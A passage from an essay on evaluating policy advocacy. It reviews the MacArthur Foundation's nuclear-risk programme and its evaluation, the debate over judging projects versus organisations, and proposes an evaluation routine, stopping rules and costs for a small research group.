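The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, paid for a much more serious evaluation. Between October 2014 and June 2020, the foundation made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations that work on nuclear risk. It wanted countries to stop producing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear weapons and eliminate their stockpiles.

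The consultancy ORS Impact became the programme's evaluator in November 2017. For *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), it interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and analysed what members of Congress had said and done about nuclear weapons. It compared the results with the programme's theory of change.

| What MacArthur wanted | By when | What ORS Impact found in 2020 |
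|---|---|---|
| Credible proposals, better-informed officials and continued dialogue between countries | Short term | Progress on some of these, though not all |
| A stable system of nuclear treaties and norms | 2025 | The system was considerably weaker than at the start |
| A negotiated agreement to end production and eliminate stockpiles | 2030 | No clear route to an agreement |

ORS Impact credited grantees with contributing to several national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and American funding for research on submarine fuel that could not be used in weapons. But it was unclear how such decisions would lead to a global agreement. Meanwhile, the United States had left three arms-control agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran.

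ORS Impact also sorted progress into three kinds. Palliative gains slow a decline, stabilising gains stop it and transformative gains reverse it. ORS Impact found mostly palliative gains in the grantees' work on treaties and norms. The distinction is useful in work on catastrophic risk because a group can do good work while the danger grows. However, a claim to have slowed a decline depends entirely on what would have happened without the work, and ORS Impact acknowledged that it was hard to isolate the programme's contribution.

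The evaluation did not establish why the larger goals were out of reach. ORS Impact suggested that the political environment was too difficult, that the data might have missed some connections, or that the theory of change had gaps. These explanations call for different responses, since a funder might wait out a hostile government but should redesign a faulty plan. MacArthur had already had a chance to redesign its plan in 2017, after Donald Trump became president. It increased its spending on protecting treaties but did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes.

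In early 2021, three of the foundation's staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explained its conclusions in *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. They wrote that grantees were having a deep impact but that the programme's goals depended on the right political conditions. They thought Joe Biden's election would help, but probably not enough to make major progress in time. The foundation then made a final investment of roughly $30 million and left the field in 2024, earlier than it had planned.

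MacArthur decided to leave at an awkward time. ORS Impact notes that the 2025 target assumed that a president who supported arms control, if elected in 2020, would need a full term to stabilise the system. Such a president won at about the time MacArthur made its decision. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, for five years.

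The evaluation was a good reason to give up the 2030 goal, but it could not show that the MacArthur Foundation should leave nuclear work, because it did not compare that work with other uses of the money. The foundation stressed that the evaluation did not assess the wider field or grantees in general, and called any broader application "a misuse of this report". It also said the evaluation was one of several things its board considered.

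The MacArthur Foundation's later account of the 2020 evaluation is more positive than the original. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the evaluation found that grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". ORS Impact's summary describes useful proposals, some national decisions and a palliative effect, but does not estimate any reduction in risk. An evaluation is a better source to learn from than the funder's summary of it.

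MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) examines the final grants through 62 interviews. Nearly half of the ten core organisations MacArthur had supported found some replacement funding, but most worried about the future. MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the field. The Hewlett Foundation's nuclear programme made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Of the four MacArthur programmes that were closing, the nuclear one left its grantees with the most acute problems, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

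### Projects or organisations?

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt would have expected a plan with dates, like MacArthur's, to run into trouble. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they argue that funders should mostly stop trying to evaluate individual advocacy projects and evaluate the organisations behind them instead.

Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns, one for health-care reform and one for a law to limit greenhouse gases. Supporters of both spent years building coalitions, working out policies and persuading the public. Congress passed health-care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, so an evaluator who copied the health-care campaign's tactics could learn the wrong lesson. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic can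 stop working once it becomes well known.

Interim goals can mislead as well. A small reform may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert opponents to a larger reform. A cause can spend decades off the agenda before it suddenly advances, so a lack of visible progress is poor evidence that the work is failing.

Teles and Schmitt would evaluate a funder's whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. They would ask whether each organisation can notice and adapt to political changes, and whether policymakers and other advocates take it seriously. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who draws on many unreliable sources and knows how far to trust each one.

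When even skilled organisations usually fail to change policy, one failure tells a funder very little about an organisation's skill. Suppose a skilled organisation succeeds in 6% of its attempts and an unskilled one in 3%, and a funder thinks an organisation is equally likely to be either. After one failed attempt, the chance that the organisation is skilled falls from 50% to 49%. After 30 independent failures in a row, it is still about 28%.

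Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, who evaluated grants for the Walton Family Foundation, disagreed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation required every advocacy project to state who would change what, when, by how much, and how anyone would know. Grantees could amend their targets along the way. As an example, they described a New Teacher Project report on teachers that the US education secretary cited in a speech. They considered this "clear and objective evidence" of impact.

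It was clear evidence of attention. The secretary may already have wanted to change how schools assess teachers and found the report useful for making the case, which Weiss called political use. For a second report, the foundation measured media coverage and downloads. Teles later gave downloads as an example of a "vanity metric" in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*.

The Walton evaluators' argument about planning is stronger. A group can still change its expectations after writing them down, and without a record it will struggle to notice that it was wrong. In another response in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, professional evaluators accepted that advocacy is hard to predict, but said they help clients state their assumptions and later check which ones failed.

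Teles does not reject all measurement. In the Firetail interview, he distinguished measuring to improve an organisation's own work from measuring to satisfy an auditor, and worried that measurement meant for improvement turns into measurement for auditors once donors start looking.

Judging organisations is also difficult in a field this small. Teles and Schmitt admit that rivals may judge one another too harshly and friends too generously. The field has only a handful of centres and a few major donors, so almost everyone a funder could ask about an organisation is its rival or its friend. A well-connected centre might keep its reputation for years without affecting policy.

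The best compromise is for groups to learn from individual projects and for funders to judge groups on a longer record. A single failed project is weak evidence of whether a group deserves money, but it can reveal a problem the group can fix, such as officials never having understood the proposal. A funder could then ask how the group responded to such problems. This would test the adaptability that Teles and Schmitt value and rely less on reputation.

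### A routine for a small group

A group can collect most of the evidence it needs as it works.

| When | What the group does |
|---|---|
| Before it starts | Records current policy, what officials already plan to do, and its own forecasts |
| After each contact | Logs who was there, what they asked and what they promised |
| Every six months | Checks the promises and the progress markers |
| Every year | Compares results with goals and decides what to change or stop |
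| Every three to five years | Pays an outsider to test its main claims |

The baseline matters most and is almost impossible to reconstruct later. If Cabinet Office officials say in 2026 that they have never considered a loss of sunlight, their decision to add an entry on it in 2028 is a real change. If they already have a draft entry in 2026, the group can claim at most that it improved the work or sped it up.

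*Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) describes counts of visits and fact sheets as necessary but not sufficient, so a group's log of its policy work should also include what officials said they would do next and which emails went unanswered. Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest asking the government contact for the "action notes", a list of what officials agreed to do after a meeting. These notes are unusually good evidence because officials write them at the time and have no reason to flatter the researchers. If the notes leave out the group's proposal, the group learns within days that the meeting probably achieved little.

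The evaluation part of the CSER checklist has 16 questions. Nearly half concern what the researchers gained, such as new skills, stronger ties and material for an academic paper. For the six-month review, four others are more useful:

- What is the current status of the engagement?
- Did the group reach its goals, and were they realistic?
- What would have happened without the engagement, and did it make a bigger change more likely?
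- What did the government's action notes record?

When researchers answer the third question in writing, they should name the best rival explanation and say what evidence would support it. Otherwise they will probably conclude that they made a difference.

CSER considered recording its policy engagement in an annual report with monthly updates, and listing public engagements on each researcher's web page. It also considered holding journal clubs about successful engagements, to discuss what had prompted a policy change and whether the work had been worth doing. Those are good questions, but the clubs should discuss at least one failure for every success. CSER should also keep its internal log separate from the public pages, because researchers are unlikely to record a meeting that went badly in a place that also promotes their work.

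The annual meeting is a good time to check forecasts. If the group gave each of 20 progress markers a 30% chance of happening within the year, about six should have happened. Suppose only one did. Unless a single event, such as an election, blocked most of the others, the group was almost certainly too optimistic and should lower its forecasts for the larger goals as well. A group with only one goal, set for 2030, would have to wait four years to learn this.

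The outside reviewer should choose which claims to test, and the group should promise in advance to publish the result. A reviewer who works closely with a group learns more about it but can become less independent. ORS Impact understood MacArthur's programme well after working with its staff for almost three years, but a newcomer might have found it easier to criticise them.

Recent reviews in the field meet only part of this standard. Sam Hilton's 2025 review of the parliamentary group and ControlAI's 2026 impact report both came from insiders, and the outside assessment of ControlAI did not trace its effect on policy. A reviewer could test ControlAI's claim that it brought about two debates in the House of Lords by first checking whether the peers who proposed them had met ControlAI beforehand. If they had, the reviewer could compare the wording of the motions with ControlAI's briefings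 and ask what else had prompted the debates.

### When to stop

A group should agree on its stopping rules before it has spent years on a proposal and become attached to it. "Stop if nothing has changed after three years" is a poor rule, because it would end work on any cause that was waiting for a policy window. It is better to tie the rules to the assumptions in the theory of change. The food group might agree to stop active work on its plan if any of these happened:

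- Officials in all three departments can explain the proposal accurately and still reject it for reasons that more research wouldn't address.
- Another organisation takes over the work and does it at least as well.
- The government adopts a version that exceeds the group's limits on harm and refuses to change it.
- By the end of 2028 no department has put anyone in charge, and two former officials with no stake in the project see no realistic route to a plan.

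A group that stops active work can still have someone spend two or three days a year updating the figures, checking that the draft plan still fits current law and keeping in touch with one official. It would then be ready if a food shortage or a new minister created an opportunity. MacArthur's grantees had much less choice, because many of them depended on the funder that was leaving. A funder can reduce the damage by announcing its rules for ending support, including how much notice it will give, when it makes the first grant. In the 2024 review, MacArthur's staff similarly recommended having a concrete plan for the end from the start.

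### What it costs

Lack of time is one of the main reasons advocates give for neglecting evaluation, according to ALNAP's *Advocacy Evaluation*. The routine costs a small team less than they might expect. Suppose three researchers each work 1,600 hours a year and together cost £250,000.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline for new goals | 20 |
| Five minutes of notes on each of 200 contacts | 17 |
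| Two half-yearly reviews, three hours per person | 18 |
| One annual meeting, seven hours per person | 21 |
| Tracing one success and one failure | 40 |
| Total | 116 |

That is about 2.4% of their time. A £20,000 outside review every four years would add £5,000 a year, or 2% of the budget.

The outside review is worth paying for only if it could change a decision, as with Barrett's value of information. If the review has a 20% chance of moving £100,000 of work from something useless to something worth that amount, the expected benefit is £20,000, which just covers the review's £20,000 cost. A group that has already decided what to do next should save the money. A group whose largest engagement was one consultation response should also save it, because it can compare its requests with the published policy in an afternoon.

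Evaluation also takes up officials' time. A civil servant who has given the group an hour of advice may resent a second hour of questions about how useful the group was. The evaluator should get as much as possible from documents first, then ask the official two or three short questions soon after the decision. Asking "What would the entry have looked like without the paper?" usually gets a more informative answer than requesting a testimonial, especially if someone from outside the group asks.
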